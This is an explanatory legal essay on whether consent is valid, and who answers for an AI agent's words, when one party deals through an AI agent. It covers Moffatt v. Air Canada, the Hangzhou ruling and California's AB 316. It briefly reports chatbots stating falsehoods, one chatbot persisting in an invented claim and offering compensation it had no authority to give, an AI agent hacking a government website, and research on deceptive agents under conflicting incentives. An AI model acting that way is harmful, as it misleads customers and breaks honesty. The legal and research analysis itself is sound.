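# What counts as valid consent when the other party is an AI agent

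## What makes consent valid, and who answers for a machine's words

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that converses, negotiates or acts towards a goal. Businesses use AI agents on their websites and telephone lines to answer questions and close sales, and private people have begun using them to shop and bargain. The deployer is the person or business that uses an AI agent to deal with others. The provider is the company that built the agent, and is often not the deployer. After an AI agent and a human reach an apparent deal, the human may object that a false statement or unfair pressure produced their consent, and the deployer may deny that the agent spoke for it.

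Judges mostly have to answer these objections with contract law and agency law, the rules on people who act for others. The American law firm FBT Gibbons expects them to keep applying existing doctrine to new facts. Few purpose-made rules exist, and some are still in draft. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers standard clauses for businesses that contract through automated systems, but the European Law Institute had not approved them as of the 28 May 2026 draft.

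In the United States, contract and agency law is mostly state law, and judges often consult summaries of it called Restatements. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) supplies the definitions of authority that American lawyers commonly use. Because a private body writes the Restatements, they are only persuasive, not binding, until a court adopts them.

One example illustrates most of the law. A bicycle shop uses an AI agent to answer customers in a chat window on its website. A customer asks about a second-hand bicycle listed at $400. After some haggling, the AI agent replies that the price is $320 and that the shop's mechanic fitted new brakes last month. The customer types "Deal." The owner is asleep and finds the exchange the next morning.

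### Agreement without a meeting of minds

Modern courts judge an offer and its acceptance by what each side communicated, and treat as agreement any words or conduct that a reasonable person would take as agreement. This standard is called objective assent. People often say that a contract needs a "meeting of the minds", but Open Casebook's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (2023), a page of teaching material for American students, presents that phrase as historical. If a contract literally needed one, the bicycle sale would fail, because the only human mind in the conversation belonged to the customer.

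The classic American case is the Supreme Court of Appeals of Virginia's *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), which is binding in Virginia and persuasive in other states. On a Saturday night before Christmas 1952, W. O. Lucy took a bottle of whiskey into A. H. Zehmer's restaurant and bet that Zehmer would not take $50,000 for his 471.6-acre farm. Zehmer wrote a one-sentence agreement to sell on the back of a restaurant check, signed it, and had his wife sign it after whispering to her that it was a joke. Lucy pocketed the paper and the next day arranged for his brother to put up half the money. Zehmer refused to go through with the sale. He said he had been "high as a Georgia pine" and had only wanted to make Lucy admit that he did not have $50,000.

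The lower court sided with Zehmer, but the higher court reversed and held that Lucy could have the farm. The judges thought Zehmer had been serious, because the two men had discussed the deal for forty minutes or more and Zehmer had rewritten the paper so that his wife could sign it too. They also held that the result would have been the same if he had been joking. Lucy reasonably believed the deal was real, and Zehmer's secret reservation could not undo his words and his signature. The one exception is that if a person means something unreasonable by his words and the other side knows it, the hidden meaning counts.

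Holder and McDonald (2026), in *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law*, trace a similar test in England to *Smith v Hughes* (1871). Their paper is law-firm commentary and has no legal authority. They think the objective test can cover offers generated by an AI system, provided the system works within limits set by people who intend to contract. They doubt that there is genuine assent where no human has read the terms.

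The doubt looks overstated. Zehmer's private state of mind did not matter in the Virginia case, so it should not matter much that the shop owner was asleep. Article 5 of the Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), written by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on international trade law, provides that a contract does not fail solely because no natural person reviewed or intervened in its formation. The Model Law takes effect only where a country enacts it.

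The objective test assumes that some person spoke or signed. Zehmer wrote on the restaurant check himself, but no person wrote "$320", and a court cannot use a test of what words outwardly mean to decide whose words they were.

The customer's consent to the bicycle sale is easy to establish because she typed "Deal" herself. Consent is harder to establish when the customer also acts through software. FBT Gibbons gives the example of a household shopping agent that buys an equivalent replacement product on terms that turn the purchase into a recurring subscription. The human only gave an instruction, perhaps weeks earlier, and chose a few settings. A court would have to decide whether that amounts to agreeing to a subscription whose terms nobody in the household had read.

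### Void, voidable and unenforceable

A person can agree and still have a way out. Clark's *Void Voidable And Unenforceable Agreements*, part of an old American treatise, defines the basic terms. A void agreement has no legal effect. A voidable contract binds one side, while the other may keep it or reject it. An unenforceable contract is valid, but nobody can sue on it or prove it in court.

Morris's *Defenses to Intent to Contract*, an open American textbook, gives physical force as the standard example of a void agreement: if someone seizes your hand and makes it sign, there is no contract. An earlier deal between Lucy and Zehmer is probably an example of an unenforceable one. By Lucy's account, seven or eight years before the two drank whiskey together, Zehmer orally accepted an offer of $20,000 for the same farm and then backed out. American states generally require a signed writing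 for a sale of land, so Lucy could not hold Zehmer to the bargain.

Most defects in consent make a contract voidable, which means the wronged person can choose whether to cancel it. Lehman and Phelps explain in *Voidable* that the contract stands until that person takes a positive step to cancel it. If the brakes on the bicycle turn out to be old, the customer can send it back, or she can decide that $320 was a good price anyway and keep it. The shop cannot use the false statement in its own chat window as a reason to get the bicycle back.

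Four defects matter most when one side is an AI agent. Misrepresentation is a false statement of fact that leads someone to agree, even if the speaker didn't know it was false. Morris gives the example of a typist who accidentally leaves the word "not" out of a letter. The letter still contains a misrepresentation, and a reader who reasonably relied on it can cancel the contract if the point was material. Misrepresentation becomes fraud when the speaker knows the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is, a state of mind lawyers call scienter. The typist rule is convenient when the speaker is software, because a court can let the customer cancel without first deciding what, if anything, a program knows.

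Undue influence is unfair persuasion of someone who is under the persuader's domination, or who justifiably trusts the persuader to respect their welfare. This definition comes from the Restatement of contract law, as quoted by ICLE, a Michigan body that trains practising lawyers. It covers pressure that involves no threats or lies. In a 1969 case that Morris reprints, South Carolina's highest court refused to enforce a doctor's contract to buy twenty acres from a sick, elderly patient for less than a third of the land's value.

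Mistake is a false belief about the facts of the deal, and courts seldom release a person from a contract over a mistake that was only their own. Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* sets out the American test. The mistake must concern a basic assumption of the contract and materially hurt the mistaken party, who must not have carried the risk of it. The other side must also have had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcement must be unconscionable, meaning grossly one-sided. In their example, an AI agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. The French hotel would normally not suspect a mistake, but it might if the booking mentioned a conference in Texas.

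Lack of authority arises only when someone acts for someone else. A legal agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, with the principal's consent. Actual authority comes from what the principal told the agent, and apparent authority comes from what the principal led the other party to reasonably believe. A legal agent who has neither does not normally bind the principal.

American courts do not always classify an agent's lack of authority the same way. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Buckeye Check Cashing, Inc. v. Cardegna* (2006), a dispute over an arbitration clause, distinguishes whether a contract is valid from whether the parties ever concluded one, and treats a signer's lack of authority as a question of the second kind, like whether the supposed debtor ever signed. The Eleventh Circuit (2023), a federal appeals court, held in a failed-bank case that an agent's lack of authority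 made an agreement at most voidable by the principal. If no contract exists, the principal need not do anything, whereas a voidable contract stands until the principal cancels it. The Eleventh Circuit was applying a special doctrine that protects transfers of a failed bank's assets, so its remark gives little support for a general rule.

### Three questions in one bicycle sale

Arguments about AI and consent tend to conflate three questions: whether the customer agreed, whether the shop obtained her agreement properly, and whether the AI agent's words count as the shop's. The third is a question of attribution, the legal term for treating a program's words or acts as those of a person or company.

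In the bicycle sale, the customer clearly agreed to buy a specific bicycle at a specific price. Whether the shop obtained her agreement properly depends on the brakes. Attribution, meaning who answers for the machine's words, doesn't depend on the brakes or on anything she thought or typed.

Whether the customer's consent is valid and whether the shop answers for its AI agent's words are separate questions. Suppose the brakes are new, but the owner had told the agent never to go below $360. The customer's consent is valid, and the only question is whether the shop must honor a price its owner did not want. Now suppose the owner is content with $320, but the brakes are old. The customer wants to cancel, and her case is far easier if the agent's false statement counts as the shop's. Attribution therefore matters for the agent's statements as well as its promises. Holder and McDonald think English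 courts would probably attribute such a statement to the deployer, though they ask whether people can be said to have "made" a representation they were unaware of.

A deployer therefore has a motive to claim its AI agent's words when the bargain is good and disown them when it is bad. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that if the law let human principals keep profitable contracts and disavow imprudent ones, nobody could safely deal with an agent. The same reasoning applies to an AI agent in a chat window.

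FBT Gibbons divides the issue slightly differently, into identity, authority and assent, and thinks that many apparent problems of assent in AI commerce are really about who acted and with what permission. The firm also points out that a court can decide whether a transaction binds a human without deciding whether a machine has consciousness, intent or legal personhood.

### The program as a tool

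On one theory of attribution, a program is an instrument and its output is its user's own act. *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, a commentary from around 2006 by the law professor DeMott, classes software with typewriters, calculators and fax machines. If a program malfunctions, even in ways neither its designer nor its user anticipated, the user's position under agency law is the same as after any other machine fault.

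An employer may avoid liability for a wrong that an employee commits on a "frolic", a personal excursion outside the job. DeMott also argues that this defense does not extend to a malfunctioning program, which is not comparable to such an employee. American e-commerce statutes call such software an "electronic agent", but the official commentary on the main one, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, describes it as a machine and a tool.

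Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law reaches much the same result. The parties may agree on their own procedure for attribution. If they have not, the article attributes what a system does to whoever uses it to do that kind of thing, and an unexpected outcome is not by itself a reason to deny this. According to the official guide, UNCITRAL deliberately kept the words "autonomous" and "decision" out of the relevant provisions to avoid suggesting that such systems have a will of their own. Article 7 leaves the consequences of attribution to other law. If a shop's AI agent accepts $4 for the bicycle, the acceptance is attributed to the shop, which can then plead mistake.

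On this theory, the owner's private floor of $360 does not help the shop. Legally, it is as if the owner had typed 320 and meant 360. Some businesses act as though this were the rule anyway. Desai and Riedl cite a 2026 newspaper report on a company founder whose AI tools handled customer service and got prices wrong. He made a commercial choice, without a court order, to honour the prices customers had seen, and he kept testing the software to prevent more errors.

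One objection to treating an AI agent like a fax machine is that a fax machine does not pick the price. Holder and McDonald contrast AI agents with electronic data interchange, which companies have used for decades to exchange automatic orders. Those systems follow predetermined rules, and a lawyer can trace each order back to a human instruction. An AI agent may settle on terms that no human anticipated or authorised. This difference is real, but it does not by itself excuse the owner, who chose the software and could limit it or have a person confirm each sale, when the customer could do none of those things.

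### The program as something like a legal agent

The rival theory treats the program, by analogy, as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. Its supporters need not think the program is a person. They want to borrow the rules on authority, which developed to deal with someone who uses judgement on incomplete instructions. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) draw the parallel that a user cannot spell out every wish to a program, just as a principal cannot to a human agent.

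In *When an AI Agent Says ‘I Agree,’ Who’s Consenting?*, Rida (2025), a trainee lawyer in Paris, gives a European version. Rida describes the AI agent as a technical means of expressing someone's will, which sounds like the tool theory, but then applies the rules of representation. Under those rules, the AI agent's acceptance binds the user only within the authority the user granted. Beyond that, it is generally unenforceable against the user unless there was apparent authority.

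For the bicycle shop, the two theories usually end in the same place by different roads.

| What happens in the chat | If the program is a tool | If the program is like a legal agent |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent accepts $320; the owner had allowed anything above $300 | The shop's own act, and binding | Actual authority, so binding |
| It accepts $320; private instructions set a floor of $360 | The shop's own act, and binding | No actual authority, but probably apparent authority, because the shop put the AI agent there to deal with customers |
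| It accepts $320; the page states that staff must approve every discount | The shop's own act, but a reasonable customer would not read it as a final offer | Neither kind of authority, so not binding |
| It accepts $4 | The shop's own act, but the shop can plead a mistake the customer had reason to notice | Apparent authority is doubtful, since few customers could reasonably believe in it |

The theories give different results when the unexpected act is on the customer's side. Suppose she sends her own AI agent to the shop with a limit of $300, and it agrees to pay $320. If the program is her tool, she owes $320. If it is like a legal agent, it exceeded its authority, and the shop has to show that something she did led it reasonably to believe the limit was higher. If she did nothing the shop could see, the loss falls on the shop, even though she chose the software. Rida proposes proving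 the agent's authority in advance. Under the European Union's new digital identity rules, a user's electronic wallet can carry an attestation that an AI agent may spend up to, say, €100, and the merchant can check it. That system was still being put in place in late 2025.

The analogy also fits poorly with agency law's own definitions. Under the Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believes the principal wants, and a court has no obvious way to apply that test to a program. Apparent authority avoids the difficulty because it depends on the customer's belief and the deployer's conduct. Desai and Riedl reject applying agency law directly to software. They use it to identify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and look to engineering for most of the remedies.

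### Why the AI agent cannot be the other party

Neither theory makes the AI agent a party to the sale. Under the Restatement, agency is a relationship to which both principal and agent assent, and "any person" may ordinarily act as an agent. DeMott explains that "person" here covers individuals, corporations, governments and other bodies that can hold rights and owe obligations, but not computer programs. Kleinberger (2011), in an American textbook, writes that a machine or program cannot be an agent even when it serves as a go-between. Holder and McDonald report the same for English law, where only persons with legal personality can make contracts, and Rida reports the same for Europe.

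The practical reason is that a contract leaves one party owning a bicycle and another owing money, and if either defaults, a court needs a defendant who can pay. Corporations have no minds either, but the law lets them own property and be sued. A legislature could in principle do the same for software. Until one does, either the bicycle contract is between the customer and the shop, or there is no contract.

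Because an AI agent has no legal personality, it also cannot be made to pay for its mistakes. A human agent who exceeds his instructions may have to cover the loss himself. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant who is allowed to spend $100 on a delivery, spends $150 and owes the extra $50. An AI agent that sells for $320 when its minimum price is $360 owes nobody anything, so the shop or the customer must bear the $40 loss unless the shop can recover it from the provider. The provider may in turn be unable to recover it from the company that supplies the underlying AI model. Stern and Greenwood found that many of these companies write terms that put heavy liability on the businesses that build agents with their models.

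## Two rulings on chatbots that said something false: Air Canada and Hangzhou

In February 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot gave wrong advice about refunds. In December 2025 a Chinese court announced that it had dismissed a claim against the operator of a chatbot that invented a university campus and then offered the user 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The outcomes differ mainly because the facts did. Both users complained of a false statement, and neither had to prove that anyone lied.

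### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The Canadian case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. That day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced fares for people who travel because a close relative has died. The chatbot answered that a customer who had "already travelled" could still get the lower rate by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page on the same website containing the airline's policy, which did not allow requests after the trip.

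Moffatt paid $794.98 for the flight out and, five days later, $845.38 for the flight back (all sums in Canadian dollars). An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. Moffatt applied for the reduction the day before flying home and was still writing to the airline in February 2023, when a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

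Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and a tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, decided the case on the documents. Moffatt had not named a legal theory. Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, which is a tort, meaning a civil wrong that does not depend on a contract. A claimant has to prove five things:

1. the company owed the claimant a duty of care;
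2. its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
3. the company made the statement negligently;
4. the claimant reasonably relied on it; and
5. the reliance caused a loss.

Rivers found a duty of care in the ordinary relationship between a service provider and its customer, and the chatbot's answer was plainly wrong. The airline mainly argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but it did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and he called it "a remarkable submission". Commentators usually attribute the "separate legal entity" theory to the airline, but the phrase is Rivers's description of the airline's argument.

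Rivers replied in a few sentences that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything on that website, and that it made no difference whether the information came from a static page or a chatbot. This is the simplest form of the tool theory of attribution, and it let him avoid any question about agency.

The link to the correct policy did not excuse the airline either. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a website was accurate and another was not, or have to check one against the other. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare.

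The finding of negligence is less well supported. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but his reasons mostly concern whether Moffatt could trust it. The Canadian technology lawyer Sookman regrets this gap, and notes that Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. With evidence of training and testing, the airline might have argued that it had taken reasonable care even though the answer was wrong.

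Sookman adds that, according to the Canadian Bar Association's magazine, the chatbot's developers had not used AI. If so, the case concerns ordinary programmed software, and courts have long held businesses to the output of such software. In a 1972 case that Sookman cites, a US federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had produced.

Rivers made no finding about contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, which contains its conditions of carriage, but did not produce the relevant part, and Rivers refused to apply terms he had not seen. He therefore did not decide whether the chatbot's answer was a promise, or whether website terms could have protected the airline.

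Moffatt claimed $880 in damages, assuming that $380 was the whole price of each flight. Rivers added taxes and airport charges to the $380 because the original tickets had included them. Air Canada was best placed to prove the true bereavement fare but offered no evidence of it, so Rivers inferred that any evidence would not have helped the airline.

| | Flight out | Flight back | Total in the decision | Total from its own items |
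|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid | $794.98 | $845.38 | $1,630.36 | $1,640.36 |
| Due at the reduced fare | $474.23 (its items add up to $464.23) | $505.25 | $979.48 | $969.48 |
| Difference | | | $650.88 | $670.88 |

Rivers awarded $650.88, which seems to be $20 too little because of two addition errors. With interest and tribunal fees, the order came to $812.02.

How Rivers calculated the damages matters more than the $20. Tort damages are meant to put people where they would have been without the false statement. Without it, Moffatt would have kept the money and not taken the flights. Rivers instead compared the price paid with the flights' market value, which he took to be the reduced fare. Moffatt therefore received about what a successful contract claim would have given, though Rivers did not rule that there was a contract.

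The Air Canada decision came from a small-claims tribunal, so it does not bind any court, in British Columbia or elsewhere. Lawyers cite it because it is short, clear and early.

### The promise in Hangzhou

The Hangzhou Internet Court has not published its judgment, but it posted a summary on its WeChat account on December 29, 2025. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons used that summary to write the fullest English account, CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026). The court's exact reasoning is therefore less certain than the Canadian tribunal's.

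The defendant ran a general-purpose chatbot app on its own large language model. In June 2025 a user named Liang, the elder brother of an exam candidate according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu's *“如果生成内容有误,我将赔偿您10万元”,全国首例因“AI幻觉”引发的侵权案在杭州宣判*, asked it about admissions to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When Liang called the chatbot a liar, it kept confirming the campus and generated an offer to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if its content was wrong, adding that he could sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. It conceded the error only when he supplied the university's own admissions information. Liang then sued the company in that court for 9,999 yuan.

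The court gave three reasons why the promise was not the company's. First, an AI system is not a "civil subject" under Chinese law, so it cannot declare an intention with legal effect or serve as the company's agent, representative or messenger. Second, there was no evidence that the company had used the app as a programmed tool to express an intention to pay compensation. Third, Liang could not reasonably rely on the text as a binding commitment by the company, given how people generally understand such systems and how uncertain their output is.

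A chatbot's lack of legal personality matters little by itself. A fax machine is not a legal person either, yet a business can make an offer by fax.

The point about tools depends on what the company set the software up to do. Under the tool theory that DeMott defends, and under Article 7 of the UNCITRAL Model Law, a business cannot disown an output merely because it was unexpected. The Hangzhou court seems to have wanted evidence that the company meant to convey this kind of commitment. A seller who deploys an AI agent to quote prices would probably meet that test. American law leaves the same point open. The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract may involve an electronic agent so long as its action is "legally attributable" to the person to be bound, and courts have to decide when it is.

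Reliance is the ground most likely to persuade a court elsewhere. A Virginia court would probably reach the same result under the objective test in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, because no reasonable user arguing with a chatbot would think that its operator had decided to pay 100,000 yuan if one answer about a campus was wrong.

The court also rejected Liang's claim for compensation for the false information itself. It classed generative AI as a service rather than a product, so he had to prove fault, and it thought strict liability would hinder innovation. Providers must review illegal content closely, but Chinese rules do not require them to guarantee that every answer is accurate. The company had put notices about AI content on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the interface. It had also completed the required security filing and shown that it used several layers of safeguards.

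Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* adds that Liang showed no actual harm, because the false information had not affected his later decisions. Neither side appealed, so the ruling is final. As a first-instance decision, it does not bind other Chinese courts, though Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, told Sixth Tone that it offers them important guidance.

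### Why one company paid and the other did not

Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed the airline's own refund policy, which the airline had written and could compare with any answer. The Chinese company had no comparable reference, because its users ask about everything, including things the company doesn't decide, such as where a university has its campuses. The Hangzhou court thought that checking all output for accuracy was beyond the company's technical ability.

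The other difference is that Moffatt suffered a loss by buying two tickets, whereas Liang found out the truth himself. If Liang's younger sibling had applied to the nonexistent campus and missed a real deadline, the claim would have been much harder to dismiss. The King & Wood Mallesons lawyers leave open what a court should do when a false answer causes serious harm, especially to minors or other vulnerable users.

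A German case suggests that the Canadian reasoning also applies to a chatbot that uses AI. On May 12, 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a beauty-treatment company whose chatbot had falsely described its two managing directors as medical specialists. Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* reports that the court held a chatbot's answers to be the conduct of the business that uses it. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the judges rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party, regardless of what data its developers had used. The ruling is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

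The cases do not go as far as making companies strictly liable for chatbot statements on their own websites, although DLA Piper thinks courts may be moving towards that in effect. In the German case, a consumer association sued under unfair-competition law and won an order to stop the false statements, so no customer had to prove a loss and none was awarded damages. The Canadian tribunal awarded damages, but only after a brief finding of negligence.

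Warnings helped the Chinese company because they were evidence that it had taken care, and because they made it less reasonable for a user to treat an answer as a commitment. Sookman notes that Air Canada does not appear to have relied on any terms disclaiming liability, although such terms are common. It is unsettled whether a notice reading "this assistant can make mistakes" would have changed the outcome.

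A general warning that the chatbot could be wrong probably should not have changed much. Users who see one in a general-purpose app can check with someone who knows, and Liang could check with the university. Customers who see the same warning under a bicycle shop's chat window would have to check with the shop, which is what they thought they were doing. A specific notice is more useful. If Air Canada's chat window had stated that only staff could approve refunds after travel, Moffatt could hardly have relied on the chatbot's answer.

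### Fraudulent, negligent and innocent misrepresentation

Misrepresentation can be fraudulent, negligent or innocent. A fraudulent speaker knows that the statement is false or is reckless about whether it is true. A negligent speaker believes it but was careless, and an innocent speaker believes it and took reasonable care. The remedies differ, even if the customer heard the same words in each case.

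Fraud is the hardest to prove. In the United States, a person suing for damages for fraud (the tort of deceit) generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of material fact, knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true (scienter), and intended the claimant to rely on it. The claimant must also have justifiably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. English law likewise distinguishes fraud from carelessness. In *Derry v Peek* (1889), the House of Lords held that a false statement honestly believed to be true is not fraudulent merely because the belief was careless.

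Claimants accept this burden because many American states allow punitive damages for fraud, and because courts are reluctant to let a disclaimer protect a business from liability for its own lies.

Cancelling a contract is much easier. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts makes a contract voidable if the other party's fraudulent or material misrepresentation induced the agreement and the recipient was justified in relying on it (section 164). A statement is material if it would be likely to induce a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knows it would be likely to induce this particular person (section 162). The reader of the typist's letter could therefore cancel, although nobody had lied.

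| Kind | Damages | Cancelling the contract (US) |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Yes, for deceit | Yes, even if the point was not material |
| Negligent | Yes, if the speaker owed a duty of care | Yes, if the point was material |
| Innocent | Usually none | Yes, if the point was material |

The bicycle customer can cancel too, but if the old brakes fail and she breaks her wrist, a refund won't compensate her for the injury. To get damages, she has to prove negligence or fraud, or find some other ground such as breach of warranty.

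Moffatt was in a similar position, having already taken the flights to Toronto and back, which could not be returned. Cancellation protects people who discover the truth while they still have something to return, so it does little for buyers who have already used a service such as travel or advice.

If a court accepted the "separate entity" argument, a shop could hold a customer to a sale that its own chatbot's false statement had produced. Under section 164, when a third party makes the false statement, the customer can cancel unless the other side gave value or materially relied on the deal in good faith and without reason to know of the falsehood. A shop that had already shipped the bicycle would fit that exception if its chatbot counted as a third party.

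### Whose knowledge counts

In the bicycle example, the owner was asleep, and the mechanic knew the brakes were old but never saw the chat. A court looking for one person who both knew the truth and made the statement will not find anyone.

A court could look for knowledge of the falsehood in the model itself. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) shows why the false sentence alone would be weak evidence. It defines deceit as an output that misrepresents what the system knows, produced with the intent to mislead the recipient and to achieve some objective, which may come from outside the system. Its example is a system that can only generate a single sentence about insider trading. A researcher who judged only by results could label this system deceitful a quarter of the time, although it has no deceptive aim. A chatbot that makes a false claim about new brakes may also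 have no such aim.

Logs would provide better evidence. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a way to grade customer-service conversations in which the customer may be owed something the company would rather not give. The grader lists every factual claim the AI agent made and checks each against the policy facts. Denying a remedy the customer is owed or inventing a fee counts as a false claim, but steering the customer towards the company's preferred option or not mentioning the remedy does not.

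A lawyer could use the same method on the bicycle chat. If the agent had the repair record and still described the brakes as new, the customer's case would be stronger than if the record was missing. But that would still not establish that anyone intended to mislead her.

A court could also look for the knowledge in the company. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) describes two ways common-law courts have done this. Under the identification doctrine, the company knows what its directing mind knows. In the shop, that is the sleeping owner. Under the broader collective knowledge doctrine, a court can add together what several employees know, so the mechanic's knowledge could count as the shop's. But many American courts refuse to find fraud by combining what innocent employees know, which seems reasonable, since the mechanic did nothing wrong.

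Recklessness is the most promising argument. An owner who learns that the AI agent invents repair histories but leaves it running knows that its confident statements have no basis. Section 162 of the Restatement covers a speaker who knows he lacks the basis he implies for his assertion. Air Canada's representative admitted the chatbot's error in February 2023. If the airline had left the answer in place, the next passenger to rely on it could have argued recklessness more easily than Moffatt could.

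Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that searching for a mind is a mistake, because law has always used intent to allocate responsibility, not to describe mental states. Courts infer intent from conduct, as in *Lucy v. Zehmer*, and impute it to corporations. When electronic agents make contracts, the decision to deploy them for transactions supplies whatever intent the law needs.

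Inferring intent from deployment works well for assent and less well for fraud. An owner who sells bicycles through an AI agent has chosen to make those sales, so it is fair to hold him to them, but that choice doesn't show that he meant to deceive anyone. If it did, every false statement by a chatbot would be fraud. The problem is more serious in criminal law, where scienter usually separates innocent from wrongful conduct. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* (2025) expresses doubt that existing law will be adequate once AI agents become common.

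### Judging AI by objective standards

Ayres and Balkin (2024), two professors at Yale Law School, would largely drop the question of what the program intended. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, they start from the premise that today's AI programs do not have intentions in the way humans do. They warn that if liability depends on intention, people could escape liability by using a program.

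They propose that where a rule requires intention, courts should presume that the program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule makes humans liable only if they acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, courts should ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably. If a human in the same role would owe a higher duty, such as a fiduciary's duty to a client, the business that uses the program should owe it too. In general, nobody should be able to reduce a duty of care by replacing a person with software.

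The justification for the proposal depends on why the law requires a guilty mind at all. In American defamation law, a public figure must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded its truth, because an easier test would scare people away from public debate. Ayres and Balkin argue that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. That is true, but the deployer pays the damages, so a small shop that fears liability may switch off a useful chat window. The proposal gives this effect little attention.

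In the bicycle example, the test would be whether the shop took sensible precautions, such as connecting the AI agent to the repair records or stopping it from discussing repairs. This is close to the test for negligent misrepresentation, which the Canadian tribunal applied without any new theory. The proposal would therefore make the least difference in an ordinary sale and the most under statutes that require scienter. Ayres and Balkin cite a 2023 US Senate securities bill that would have removed the scienter requirement for AI unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent the violation.

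Gervais and Nay cite Ayres and Balkin as an example of "metaphysical denial", the view that AI cannot have intentions because it lacks mental states. The criticism is only partly fair, since Ayres and Balkin would also let courts ascribe intentions to programs. In practice, the two approaches differ in how serious a wrong a court could find. If a court may treat an AI agent's false statement as intentional, the deployer could face the consequences of fraud, whereas a court that asks only whether the deployer was reasonable can find carelessness at worst.

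*Acting with AI* (2026) objects that most judges and juries lack the machine-learning expertise to judge the "reasonableness" of an AI system's outputs. Ayres and Balkin would judge people's precautions instead, which helps, but a jury would still have to assess training data, filters and testing. The burden of evidence can reduce this difficulty. *Acting with AI* suggests that when a company's logs are missing or self-serving, a court may draw an inference against whoever controlled the logging. Rivers did much the same when Air Canada offered no evidence of its own bereavement fare.

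Under a reasonableness test, a customer misled by a careful deployer's AI agent gets no damages, as happened to Liang in Hangzhou, although an American customer could still cancel a contract that the false statement induced. The test is unnecessary when a shop owner instructs the AI agent to describe every old brake as new. This is ordinary fraud, because he knows the statement is false and intends customers to believe it.

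### Laws that bar the defense "the AI did it"

Some legislatures have ruled out in advance the defense that an AI acted autonomously. California's AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46, applies when someone sues a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly caused harm. The defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", but may still raise any other defense, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others.

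According to the California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an official analysis of the bill, no defendant had tested the defense in court, and the measure was "largely preemptive". TechNet, a network of technology executives, objected that the bill could impose strict liability and would eliminate arguments about foreseeability and user error. This objection is weak because the enacted text expressly preserves evidence on foreseeability and on other people's fault. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong.

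AB 316 does not solve the scienter problem either. A company that defends a fraud claim by arguing that none of its staff knew the statement was false is denying something the claimant has to prove, rather than blaming the machine's autonomy. Contract disputes may also fall partly outside AB 316, because a deployer who argues that it never agreed to a price is disputing the agreement, not who caused a harm.

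Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contains a narrower rule, which the legislature amended in 2026. Defendants cannot use as a defense that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or furthered the violation. The rule covers only statutes that Utah's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces, so it does not directly govern private misrepresentation claims, though the chapter leaves other remedies intact. The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256* similarly prevents defendants from escaping libel or slander claims on the ground that generative AI created the communication.

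The US has no comparable federal rule, but the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has spoken on the issue. At a Reuters event in Austin on September 25, 2026, Andrew Ferguson was asked about an AI agent that had hacked a government website. *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (Bolt, 2026) quotes his promise to resist "anthropomorphizing of these tools" and his view that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. Ferguson said companies had claimed that their agents broke loose, although audit trails showed that people had instructed them.

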